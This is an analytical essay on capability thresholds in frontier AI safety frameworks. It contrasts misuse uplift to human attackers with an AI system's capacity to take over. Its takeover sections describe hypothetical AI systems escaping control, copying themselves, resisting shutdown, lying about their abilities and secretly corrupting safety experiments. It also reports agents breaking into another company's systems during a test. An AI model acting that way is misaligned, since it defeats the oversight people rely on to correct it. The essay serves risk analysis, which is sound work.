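# Help for human attackers or power to overcome humanity: two ways to mark where AI capability stops being safe

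## What it means to set a limit on safe AI capability

A limit on safe artificial intelligence (AI) capability is a level of ability above which a system needs stronger precautions than an ordinary product does, or should not yet exist. People who propose such limits have two dangers in mind. One is that an AI system might give meaningful help to someone who wants to do mass harm, for instance by coaching an amateur through making a biological weapon. The other is that a system might become able to defeat humanity's attempts to stop it, so that people could not regain control if it turned against them. A system could pose one danger without the other, so a limit that suits one may be badly placed for the other.

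### How a capability threshold works

Developers set out their limits in frontier safety frameworks, which are published documents that say which capabilities a developer treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them ("frontier" refers to the most capable general-purpose systems of the day). The research organisation METR introduced the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published an early example that September. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to write one. By December 2025 twelve companies had published one, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), and nine of the twelve documents contained capability thresholds.

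A capability threshold is a stated level of AI ability at which a developer promises to take stronger precautions. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives a typical example: if a model can meaningfully help novices create and deploy weapons of mass destruction, the developer will tighten security, control who can use the model and for what, and add real-time monitoring.

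To write such a promise, the developer first traces a route from the model to a disaster, say from a series of questions about microbiology to an epidemic. It then picks an ability without which the route would fail, makes that ability the threshold, and tests each new model for it. A model that falls short can go ahead under the usual precautions. If a model reaches the threshold, the developer decides whether it is acceptable once safeguards are in place. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a survey by an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, describes this decision as a separate test. Safeguards are the refusals, filters, access limits and security that stop people from using or stealing a dangerous capability. A model that reaches the threshold can usually still be released if the developer judges the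 safeguards good enough.

The tests seldom show clearly whether a model has crossed a threshold. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers could not rule out that their new models had done so, and applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. Similarly, in August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* reported preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might meet the company's highest threshold for cyberattack ability, and set out stronger security and monitoring for its research. Keeping such promises can be expensive. The new monitoring adds about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). As that headline suggests, the arrangement is also weakened by the company's ability to rewrite its own rules.

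### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A capability threshold describes what a model can do, but it doesn't specify how much harm people are prepared to accept. A risk threshold does this by limiting the acceptable level of estimated risk, where risk combines the likelihood of a harm with its severity. This definition comes from *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024), the usual reference for the distinction between the two kinds of threshold.

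Other industries have used risk thresholds for decades. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. The British nuclear regulator treats the risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. An AI threshold might be that the likelihood of criminals using a given system to cause a specified amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a set number of percentage points.

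Some invented numbers show how the two kinds of threshold connect. Suppose that N groups a year attempt a biological attack, that access to an AI system raises each group's chance of success by Δp, and that a successful attack kills D people. Then

added expected deaths per year = N × Δp × D.

If N = 10, D = 1,000, and society will accept at most one added expected death a year, then Δp can be at most 1/10,000, or 0.01 percentage points. The risk threshold is the one added expected death a year. The capability threshold is the level of biological skill in the model that would push Δp above 0.01 percentage points.

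This calculation also shows why nobody runs AI development this way yet. A trial with a few hundred volunteers could not detect a change of 0.01 percentage points. Nobody knows N with any confidence, and if N doubled, the permitted Δp would halve even though the model had not changed. Koessler and colleagues argue more generally that risk estimates have to rely on modelling and expert judgement because there is little data from past incidents, and that a company that wants to release a model has a reason to produce low estimates. Testing what a model can do is much easier. They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to go ahead.

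The drawback of a capability threshold is that capability is only a proxy for risk. The danger from a given skill also depends on how many malicious people want to use it, how competent they are and how well society has prepared. Computing power is an even cruder proxy, useful for little more than picking out models for closer scrutiny, as the European Union's AI Act does with a threshold of 10^25 training operations. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) presents capability thresholds as a workable compromise for the same reasons, and found that they were the most common kind.

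Companies have mostly adopted the last part of the recommendation and skipped the first. Bengio and colleagues note that frameworks, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power, typically contain no explicit quantitative risk threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) argues more broadly that emerging practice often departs from established risk management. A company that sets a capability threshold is still deciding how much risk is tolerable, but only implicitly. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to make that decision. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since moved in that direction by proposing that regulators have the power to block training or release when they judge the risk unacceptable, as Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. To use that power, regulators would need some view of how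 much risk is too much.

### Two notions of danger

Koessler and colleagues suggest measuring how much an AI system adds to a danger that already exists without AI, such as cyberattacks. When AI creates a new danger, as in their example of an AI system that goes rogue, there is no existing level of risk to subtract. Help for human attackers is the first kind of danger, and power to overcome humanity is the second.

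Misuse uplift is how much an AI system increases a human attacker's chance of causing serious harm, or the scale of that harm, compared with a stated baseline. The baseline is what the attacker is assumed to have without the system being tested, such as textbooks, a search engine, and perhaps last year's models. For example, a chatbot provides uplift if a biology student who failed to grow a dangerous pathogen using a library and the internet succeeds when the chatbot diagnoses each failed attempt. The choice of baseline can change the result. The Frontier Model Forum found that Anthropic used a fixed 2023 baseline for its first assessment of a model's risk, while Microsoft compared a model with the tools currently available. A model that only matched its free competitors might look dangerous compared with the tools of 2023 but harmless compared with current ones.

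Takeover capability is an AI system's ability, if it tried, to gain lasting power over humanity against the resistance it would meet. For example, a system with this capability could copy itself onto computers beyond its developer's reach, earn money, recruit human helpers, and hold off every effort to shut it down until nobody could try again. Applying this definition requires specifying the resistance (who would notice, how soon, and what they could do about it) rather than a human attacker.

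The words "if it tried" separate an AI system's ability to take over from its inclination to do so. A misaligned system, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, may be too weak to take over, and a system that could take over may behave entirely well. Takeover capability also differs from what Bengio and colleagues call a loss of control scenario, in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control with no clear path to regaining it. Such a scenario is an event rather than an ability, and it may not require much power on the AI's part, because people might hand over so many decisions that they could no longer take them back. Sabotage, in which an AI system damages the work, decisions or safety checks of the organisation that uses it, requires much less ability than takeover. It could contribute to a takeover, but a system that can spoil an experiment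 or hide a fault in some code is not necessarily able to overpower humanity.

Capability thresholds can be based on misuse uplift (misuse thresholds) or on takeover capability (takeover thresholds). Frameworks also contain automated-research thresholds, which concern the point at which AI replaces AI researchers or greatly speeds up AI progress. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*, relaying a TechCrunch article, reports that Anthropic recently warned investors that future models may soon reach the company's own threshold of this kind. Faster research matters because it could carry AI past other limits before anyone has prepared for them, even though it does not by itself kill or overthrow anyone.

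### Who acts, and what is lost

Misuse and takeover differ in both who acts and what is lost. In misuse, a person acts with an AI system's help, and many lives are lost. In takeover, the AI system itself acts, and humanity loses control over its own future. Since either actor could cause either loss, there are four cases.

| | Many lives are lost | Control over the future is lost |
|---|---|---|
| **A person acts, with AI help** | A novice follows an AI system's guidance, makes a known pathogen and releases it | A small group uses AI systems to run an army and police that obey only the group, and nobody can remove it from power |
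| **The AI system acts** | An AI system connected to laboratory equipment makes and spreads a pathogen without human help | An AI system escapes its developer's control and defeats every attempt to regain it |

The debate usually compares the novice with the escaped system, which differ in both the actor and the loss. The other two combinations of actor and loss are easy to overlook.

Existing thresholds do address automated laboratories. OpenAI's framework, as quoted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, describes dangerous capabilities as things an AI might "help someone do" or "do on its own". The framework's highest biological threshold includes a model that completes the synthesis of a biological threat without human intervention. The line between helping someone and acting alone is blurry in such a case, since a person may have given the order and then taken no further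 part.

Neither notion fits the small group with the obedient army well. The group is plainly misusing AI, but the Frontier Model Forum reports that frameworks measure catastrophe by severe harm to many people or by economic damage of tens of billions of dollars, and a nearly bloodless seizure of power could fall short of both. A takeover threshold would not cover this case either, because the AI systems in the story obey some humans.

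Who causes the harm and what is lost need to be kept apart in practice, because precautions depend largely on the actor, while the loss determines what can be repaired afterwards. A filter that refuses questions about pathogens hinders human attackers once outsiders can reach the model. If the AI system itself may act, the danger starts before release. In July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. Under OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to use by the company's staff, and another before outside release. OpenAI also holds that frontier training should take place without live internet access. Repair is possible even after a terrible epidemic, because the survivors can change the rules, but people who have permanently lost control cannot do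 so.

### Capability as a line with two edges

One can picture capability as a single line on which AI systems move to the right as they improve. The lower edge, U, is where AI becomes good enough for the work people want from it. The upper edge, which one hopes is further along, is where AI becomes dangerous in the chosen sense. The capability levels between the two edges are the useful-and-safe range.

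The range of capability in which AI is both useful and safe depends on which sense of "safe" is chosen. Let U be the point at which an AI system becomes useful for a given task, M the point at which it gives serious help to people who would misuse it, and T the point at which it could take over. For someone who worries about misuse, the range runs from U to M. For someone who worries only about takeover, it runs from U to T. If M is below U, the first range is empty, because AI becomes dangerous before it becomes useful for the task. The definitions don't fix the order of these points or the distances between them. U also varies with the task, since drafting letters requires far less capability than finding new medicines. Any plan to use AI while it is still safe therefore needs a task whose U is below the chosen limit, M or T.

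The line is a simplification, and in places a bad one. AI capabilities are "jagged", as Bengio and colleagues put it. Early in 2026, leading systems could reach gold-medal standard on mathematical olympiad questions but still struggled to count the objects in a picture. A system that knows a great deal of virology but is very bad at long-term planning could be past M and nowhere near T, and another system might have the opposite profile. Sometimes the two edges concern the same skill. Koessler and colleagues point out that a model that helps scientists develop new pharmaceuticals might also help terrorists develop new toxins. For that skill, there may be hardly any room between useful and dangerous. The upper edges would also move to the right if vaccines or computer security improved, even if the AI stayed the same.

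A more accurate picture would have a separate axis for every skill and an irregular safe region in the middle, but the single line is enough to raise three questions that matter for choosing a limit. The first is why M, rather than T, became the limit that most developers publish. The Frontier Model Forum observes that AI frameworks give misuse more attention than risk management in other sectors does. The second is how far apart M and T are. The choice between them makes little practical difference if the distance is small, but if it is large, a great deal of useful work may require capabilities that fall between them. The third is what goes wrong when people treat M and T as one point, for example by taking a model's poor performance at teaching people about weapons as evidence that it could not escape control.

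## Misuse uplift: how much an AI system helps a human attacker

The point M, at which an AI system gives serious help to people who would misuse it, depends on what counts as help. A chatbot that explains how viruses replicate helps everyone who asks, including the few who intend harm, but so does a school textbook. To place M, we have to know how much more harm people can do with the AI system than without it.

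### Calculating the added harm

Splitting the Δp of the earlier formula into its two parts gives

added expected harm = N × (p₁ − p₀) × D.

Here p₁ is the chance that an attempt succeeds with the AI system, and p₀ is the chance without it. N is still the number of attempts a year, and D is still the harm from one success.

Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt an attack that would kill 10,000 people, and that an AI system raises each attacker's chance of success from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000. Without AI, the expected toll is 1,000 × 1/100,000 × 10,000 = 100 deaths a year. With AI it is 1,000, so the system adds 900 expected deaths a year. An attack would succeed about once a decade instead of once a century, so most years would still pass without any deaths.

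The AI system has multiplied the chance of success by ten, an increase of only 0.009 percentage points. A threshold should use the absolute increase, multiplied by the number of attempts and the deaths per success, because that product is the expected number of extra deaths. The ratio alone can overstate or understate the danger. With the same attackers and the same weapon, a tenfold rise from one in a billion to one in 100 million would add about one death every eleven years, while a 50% rise from 1 in 100 to 1.5 in 100 would add 50,000 deaths a year.

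Researchers often report the ratio anyway. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose it as the main measure of uplift. They divide people's performance with AI by their performance without it. They prefer this measure because it has no units, so studies that count correct answers can be compared with studies that measure speed. If people can't do the task at all without AI, the ratio is infinite, which they treat as a warning that calls for the closest scrutiny. The difference needs no special rule for that case, since a rise from zero to 1 in 10,000 adds 1,000 deaths a year in the example. It is also hard to know that a chance is zero. If none of 20 unaided volunteers succeeds, their true success rate could still be as high as 14%.

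The better argument for the ratio is that it might carry over from a harmless exercise to a real attack. AI might multiply a student's chances of finishing a laboratory exercise and of causing an epidemic by a similar amount, even though a 7% chance of the first does not mean a 7% chance of the second. It would therefore be sensible to measure the ratio on a safe task, estimate p₀ separately, and convert the result into added harm. The estimate of p₀ will be largely guesswork. Choosing a permitted ratio involves the same guess, although a threshold stated as a ratio doesn't show it.

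AI may also change N and D, which the formula holds fixed. More people may attempt an attack once success looks possible. If N doubled to 2,000 in the example, the added toll would be 1,900 deaths a year. Help with designing a worse weapon would raise D. Experiments with volunteers usually measure only the effect on p.

### What the attacker has without the system

The value of p₀ depends on the baseline. The table uses the same invented model as the example, with its 10 in 100,000 chance of success, and varies only what the attackers would have had without the model.

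| Available without the new model | Chance of success without it | Ratio | Added expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textbooks and a library | 0.2 in 100,000 | 50 | 980 |
| The internet, but no AI | 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 900 |
| The internet and the best AI models of 2023 | 2 in 100,000 | 5 | 800 |
| Rival models already released | 9 in 100,000 | 1.1 | 100 |

If a regulator allowed 500 added deaths a year, the model would pass only when compared with its rivals. The choice among the older baselines matters less than you might expect from the ratios. Changing the baseline from the library to the models of 2023 cuts the ratio from 50 to 5, but it reduces the added deaths by less than a fifth.

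A company deciding whether to withhold a model can reasonably compare it with what rivals already offer, since withholding it would prevent only the extra harm. But every company can reason this way in turn. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the chance of success by 1 in 100,000 over the one before. Measured this way, each adds 100 deaths a year, which is under the regulator's limit of 500, but together they add 1,000. A fixed baseline includes the accumulated harm, though it also attributes to each new model help that attackers could get elsewhere. It seems best to use the fixed baseline to judge how dangerous AI has become, and the moving one to judge what a particular release would change.

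Anthropic has kept the fixed baseline. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.8 (the testing report released with the model), Anthropic measures uplift against what a well-resourced team could do with, for example, the best models of 2023. When it released a later model, Fable 5, Anthropic described uplift more loosely, as help with serious harm that attackers could not have gotten elsewhere.

The baseline should not include a model that attackers can't use. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi warns against a kind of double counting, in which a company holds back one model as too dangerous, then argues that a slightly weaker model needs no extra precautions because the stronger one exists. He doesn't think Anthropic did this with Opus 4.8, but the company did skip some of its more expensive tests on the grounds that Mythos Preview, which was not on general release, was more capable. A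 rival's model should also be left out of the baseline if its safeguards work.

### Who the attacker is

The same model helps some attackers much more than others. CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a think-tank guide to testing AI models, describes an attacker climbing a ladder to reach a gate, which represents the harmful outcome. Money, expertise, equipment and materials are rungs, and each attacker starts with some of them. AI can add rungs such as advice or computer code, but not a laboratory. A novice might gain many rungs from AI and still fall well short, while a trained team with a laboratory might need only one more to reach the gate.

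Suppose five funded teams a year attempt the same attack alongside the 1,000 novices in the example, and the AI system raises each team's chance of success from 1 in 100 to 3 in 100. That adds 5 × 2/100 × 10,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year, slightly more than the novices account for, although the teams' chance only tripled. The system might also raise a state weapons programme's chance from 50% to 52%. If fear of retaliation kept states to one attempt in ten years, that would add 20 expected deaths a year. A developer would miss more than half of the total if it tested only novices, or if it tested everyone but looked only for large proportional increases.

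Recent work on designing genomes shows that how much AI helps can depend on the user's expertise and equipment. CSIS describes researchers who used AI models to design viruses that infect bacteria, made nearly 300 of the designs in the laboratory and found 16 that worked. They needed expert knowledge, specially adapted models and a great deal of laboratory screening. CSIS points out that a novice could do little with such a tool, but a well-equipped laboratory might do much more. Similarly, Anthropic judged that Opus 4.8 gave limited help to attackers who could not otherwise develop a novel weapon, but was unsure how much the model might speed up those who already had the expertise.

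A usable threshold therefore has to specify both the attacker and the baseline. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes an earlier version of Anthropic's threshold that did so in unusual detail. The company would compare what attackers could achieve using full access to the model with what they could achieve using "2023-level online resources". It assumed that the attackers had funding and up to a year, but no initial specialised expertise.

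### How researchers measure uplift

Nobody can run an experiment on real attacks, so researchers give volunteers a harmless task that needs similar skills. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend at least three conditions: people working with ordinary tools such as search engines, AI working alone, and people working with AI. The AI-only condition shows whether the people contribute anything or merely pass on the model's output. This matters in hacking, where the whole task happens on computers and AI agents can do much of the work, as OpenAI's did when they broke into Hugging Face. If the AI does everything, a novice and an expert have the same chance of success, so the novice has gained far more.

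The harmless task is the weak point of any such study. Vaccaro and colleagues want researchers to check that performance on it predicts performance on similar tasks before they apply the results to the dangerous one. They suggest an R² above 0.25 on new data as an example of sufficient prediction, which means that performance on the harmless task accounts for more than a quarter of the variation in performance on the others. That is a low standard for a decision about epidemics, and even a much higher R² would not test whether the results carry over from harmless tasks to harmful ones.

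The usual statistical practices also need to change, because overlooking a dangerous model does more harm than a false alarm. Vaccaro and colleagues ask for trials large enough to have a 95% chance of detecting the smallest uplift that matters, and give a fivefold uplift as an example. They also argue that developers shouldn't treat "no significant difference" as evidence of safety. To claim that a model is safe, a developer should show that its uplift falls within limits set in advance. This is good advice, but the fivefold figure suits novices better than experts, because a threefold rise was enough to add 1,000 deaths a year for the funded teams above.

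### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public test of this kind in a physical laboratory. LLMs are large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. The researchers recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the relevant laboratory methods. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone, in four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together imitate the production of a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers gave them safety training, a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, and left them to work out the methods.

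A random draw gave 77 participants access to the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 had the internet but no AI. The models ran without safety classifiers, the filters that would normally block dangerous requests. Everyone had received four hours of training in using LLMs before the draw, and the staff who judged the samples didn't know which group had produced them.

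Hong and colleagues decided in advance to judge the result by how many people completed the three central tasks. Four of the 77 participants with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A gap this small could easily arise by chance.

The trial had little power to detect a moderate benefit because so few people finished. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. Given the rate they saw in the internet group, they calculate that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut participants' chances by three-quarters or more than doubled them. A fivefold uplift lies well outside the interval.

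Results on the individual tasks were slightly more favourable to AI. In growing cells, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, against 55.3% of the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps tracked. The researchers then pooled all five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI multiplies a novice's chance of success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They estimated the probability of any benefit at about 85%. They devised this analysis after low completion rates had weakened the planned one, so it deserves less trust.

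Putting the estimate into the formula is still useful. In the invented example, the novices caused 100 expected deaths a year without AI. If AI multiplied their chance of success by 1.42, it would add 42 expected deaths a year, with an interval from 26 fewer to 162 more. This assumes that the ratio for one laboratory task also holds for a whole attack, which is doubtful. An attack requires success at many tasks in a row, and if AI gave the same independent boost at each of five steps, the chance of completing them all would rise almost sixfold. The trial shows no sign of such compounding, since the same statistical model gives a ratio of only 1.32 for completing the three central tasks together. But only nine people completed all three, so the trial was unlikely to detect compounding even if it occurred.

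Several things seem to have held the AI group back. In the DNA assembly task, the models often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Participants who used the models more did no better at growing cells than those who used them less. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, presumably because handling a flask is easier to learn by watching someone do it.

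Some of these obstacles will probably shrink faster than others. Hong and colleagues note that newer tools built for biology make far fewer mistakes when analysing sequences, and that people will get better at using AI. They warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate. The trial ended in August 2025, so it can't show how much the models of 2026 would help. It also provides little evidence about trained scientists, and because the participants had a working laboratory from the start, it doesn't show whether a novice could set one up.

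Written tests can't fill the gap. Opus 4.8 scored 0.47 on a practical virology test on which experts averaged 0.22, and Anthropic reports 0.57 for Mythos Preview. But leading models were already beating experts on biology tests in 2025, and the novices in the trial gained little from them. This also complicates Vaccaro and colleagues' proposal to predict the uplift of new models from their test scores and keep human trials mostly for spot checks. Nobody could rely on such predictions without several trials like Hong's, each with different models. For Opus 4.8, Anthropic ran only automated tests of biological ability and no uplift trial.

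Studies in which people only write plans tend to find larger effects. CSIS cites one in which non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. A ratio of odds can sound larger than the change in probability. If 10% of people succeeded with the internet alone, 4.7 times the odds would mean about 34% succeeded with AI, and if 50% succeeded with the internet alone, about 82% would with AI. This is still a much bigger effect than Hong's team found in the lab, which suggests that AI helps novices plan the work more than it helps them carry it out.

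Anthropic has also tested people with more training. *CB Threat Models*, notes on the company's assessment of Mythos Preview, describes trials in which biologists with doctorates but no weapons expertise attempted tasks with and without the model. In a trial about a catastrophic biological scenario, no participant produced a plan that expert graders considered both credible to carry out and greatly improved by the model.

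### Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons

Between February and July 2026, Anthropic rewrote the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in its frontier safety framework. The February version (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*) and the July version (*Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4*) show how much can depend on the definition of help.

| | Version 3.0, February 2026 | Version 3.4, July 2026 |
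|---|---|---|
| **Help from the model** | It can "significantly help" attackers | It can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts, so that a team need not recruit one of a few hundred world-leading specialists |
| **Attacker** | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert backing | A well-resourced team, for example with millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| **Work covered** | Creating or obtaining a weapon and deploying it | Everything from design to deployment |
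| **Potential harm** | Far beyond that of COVID-19 | Comparable to that of COVID-19, or worse |
| **Baseline** | None stated | The best AI models of 2023 |

The wording changed in version 3.3, which took effect on 26 May 2026, and version 3.4 kept the change. In the policy's list of changes, Anthropic says the revision was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". In the system card for Opus 4.8, it calls the revision a clarification of what it had always intended. It adds that its earlier arguments for why a model had not crossed the old threshold would also show that the model had not crossed the new one. The reverse does not hold, because a model could meet the February description but fall short of the May one.

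thezvi objects that the new threshold is "strictly harder" to reach and that the change weakens the policy. In his view, the shortage of top virologists is only one of many barriers to a novel weapon, and a well-funded state might manage with less distinguished ones. He also doubts that a model has to cover every stage of the work to make the difference. He is right about the kind of help. Suppose a model triples an expert-backed team's chance of building something far worse than COVID-19, but the team still needs a world-leading specialist. The model has helped significantly, so it crosses the old threshold, but it doesn't cross the new one.

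"Strictly" is too strong, however, because he doesn't discuss the lower level of harm. As written, the new threshold requires more help from the model but less resulting harm, so a model that could replace the specialist in developing a weapon about as bad as COVID-19 would cross the new threshold but not the old one.

In practice the threshold seems to have moved up, because Anthropic's decisions have depended on how much the model would help an attacker. The company had found that Mythos Preview fell short because it was weak at open-ended scientific reasoning, strategic judgement and telling good hypotheses from bad. These weaknesses are reasons to doubt that a model could replace an expert, and are unrelated to how deadly the weapon would be. In June 2026, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 did not cross the new threshold either, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models.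 It also thought that, without safeguards, Mythos 5 "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That comes very close to the February wording, under which the main question left would have been whether the damage could go far beyond that of COVID-19.

Crossing the threshold would commit Anthropic to extending its protections to a wider set of uses. It developed those protections primarily against attackers with relatively modest resources and expertise. In September 2026 Anthropic again judged, "with some uncertainty", that a model, Mythos 5.1, did not cross the threshold. It released the related Fable 5.1 with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5.

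The new text improves on the old one by stating a baseline and describing the attacker more precisely. Replacing an expert is also easier to test for than "significant" help, since graders can compare a model's plans with a specialist's. But it is a poor measure of uplift as the formula defines it. Suppose that five well-resourced teams a year attempt an attack that would kill a million people, and that a model raises each team's chance of success from 1% to 4% by speeding up its work and catching its mistakes. The model would add 150,000 expected deaths a year, but it would not cross the threshold if each team still had to recruit its specialist.

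## Takeover capability: whether an AI system could defeat humanity if it tried

Takeover capability is how likely an AI system would be to defeat humanity if it tried. Unlike misuse uplift, it involves no comparison with an attempt made without AI, because the AI system is the attacker.

### A chance of success under stated conditions

Call that chance W:

W = P(lasting power over humanity | every copy tries; skills, access, defences).

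The vertical bar means "given that". Access covers whatever the system can reach at the start, such as computers, money, laboratories, weapons and people. Defences are everything in the system's way, from a locked server room to an army.

The words "every copy" are there because a developer may run thousands of copies of one model at once. A single copy's failure to escape in a test is weak evidence of what 100,000 copies could do together. "Tries" means the system uses all its ability, including patience. A system that behaves perfectly for two years while waiting for control of more computers counts as trying throughout.

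Access can matter as much as skill. Suppose a model's chance of taking over, W, is 1 in a million while researchers test it on an isolated computer. W rises to 1 in 10,000 when the company puts the model in charge of computer security. Some years later, governments let copies of it run the power grid and much of the army, and W reaches 1 in 10. These numbers are invented, but W can rise in this way without anyone retraining the model.

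The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a spectrum of takeover scenarios that differ in how much power people have granted to AI systems. At one end, an AI system with almost no granted power breaks out of a high-security laboratory and takes over. At the other, people have already handed control of companies, courts and militaries to AI systems, which then turn on people who can no longer stop them. The power that people grant makes the remaining power easier to seize. For example, an AI system can sabotage a laboratory's security more easily if it does most of the security work.

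T, the point on the capability line at which a system could take over, is therefore the level of skill at which W passes some limit, given a stated degree of access and stated defences. T changes if the access or the defences change. A developer would do well to assume the widest access a model is likely to get while it is in use, because customers keep connecting models to new tools long after testing ends.

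### Brilliance or numbers

The best-known term for a winning position is "decisive strategic advantage", which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in *Superintelligence* (2014) as an advantage in technology and other resources large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom mostly had in mind a system far better than any human at skills such as strategy, hacking and persuasion, but his definition covers any advantage of that size, whatever its source.

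Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AI systems about as able as people could defeat humanity if there were enough of them. He thought there probably would be, because training a model takes far more computing than running it. Suppose that training takes 10^30 operations and that one copy needs 10^14 operations a second, or about 3 × 10^21 a year. The computers that trained the model could run about 300 million copies for a year, which is in line with his estimate of several hundred million. Karnofsky imagined these AI systems earning money, recruiting human allies and setting up computers that people could not easily reach.

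The figure of 300 million depends heavily on guesses about how much computing power a human-level system would need. The copies would also start out in buildings owned by others, and people could cut their power. Still, the owners would have a strong commercial incentive to run as many copies as they could find work for. Karnofsky's argument makes it hard to assume that an AI would have to be a superhuman genius to reach T.

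### Being able, trying and succeeding

The risk of a takeover over some period splits into three parts:

risk = P(an able system exists) × P(it tries, if able) × P(it succeeds, if able and trying).

Suppose a system counts as able to defeat humanity if an attempt would have at least a 1% chance of success. Suppose also that there is a 20% chance that such a system exists within ten years, a 10% chance that it then tries, and a 30% chance that the attempt succeeds. The risk is 0.2 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.6%. Limits on capability reduce the first factor, and better alignment reduces the second. Better defences reduce the third, and also the first, because fewer systems would reach the 1% cut-off.

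The formula ignores attempts by systems below the cut-off. With a cut-off of W = 1%, those attempts add at most 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.08%, if such systems try as often as those above it. With a cut-off of 10%, they could add up to 0.8%, which is more than the 0.6% in the example. A takeover threshold should therefore be set at a low chance of success, well below the point where the AI system would probably win.

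Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains the best-known attempt to estimate numbers like these. He gave the following probabilities for the period up to 2070, each assuming the earlier steps had happened.

| Step in Carlsmith's argument | His estimate | Part of the split |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI with advanced skills, planning and strategic awareness | 65% | Able |
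| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | Able |
| Aligned systems are much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive | 40% | Tries |
| Some systems seek power in ways that do over a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | Tries |
| This grows until humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | Succeeds |
| The result is an existential catastrophe | 95% | (A judgement of how bad the outcome is) |

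The product is about 5%, and Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. His steps match the three parts only roughly, since the first describes a kind of system and doesn't require any particular W. He put the chance of success at 40%, so he thought people would more likely than not stop the AI systems even after they had done a trillion dollars of damage.

The middle factor isn't independent of the first. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a long critique of Anthropic's latest risk assessment, thezvi points out that a system might misbehave only when it has "the leverage to gain a lot from doing this". Good behaviour by systems too weak to take over is therefore some evidence about how stronger ones will behave, but it is weakest for systems that could take over, which are the ones that matter here.

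### What falls short of a takeover

If an AI system released a pathogen that killed 100 million people, the survivors would still run the world and would probably shut down data centres over the following months. A takeover could begin without any deaths if people gave in because the system controlled their water and electricity. Carlsmith describes AI systems as the dominant actors on the planet "with humans sidelined, or dead", so his account includes takeovers that people survive.

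An AI system wouldn't gain power over humanity just by copying itself beyond its developer's control. A copy on rented servers has to pay for them, and the provider can cut it off. Carlsmith lists escape as one of many ways to seek power, alongside resisting shutdown, lying about its abilities and manipulating users. In his sense, control is lost when such behaviour goes so far that nobody can correct it. This doesn't require a single system to be in charge, since many AI systems with different aims could go rogue separately, compete with one another and still collectively end up with all the power.

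In a pilot assessment of its own models, Anthropic (2025) used "sabotage risk" for misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes. This includes actions by a model that could not defeat humanity itself. Suppose such a model secretly corrupts a safety experiment. Its developer relies on the false result and gives a far more capable successor control of the company's computers. The sabotage raises the risk from the successor, even though the first model's W stays close to zero.

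Humanity could also lose its influence gradually, without an attack. A bank might let AI decide on loans, and a ministry might let it draft the rules for banks. A few decades later, nobody might understand either job well enough to take it back. Carlsmith does not count voluntary transfers of power as a loss of control. That seems right for defining takeover, since no AI system had to defeat anyone. But each transfer widens the access that AI systems start with, so handing over more decisions may raise W even if the AI itself does not improve.

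### Takeovers that people direct

Anyone who wants to seize a country needs soldiers and officials to cooperate, and coups fail when enough of them refuse. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research group Forethought argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove this check by doing the work of the people who might refuse. They worry about a head of state who fills the army and civil service with AI systems loyal to him personally. They also consider systems with secret loyalties, which appear to serve everyone while following one person's hidden instructions, and a handful of people getting exclusive access to AI exceptionally good at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

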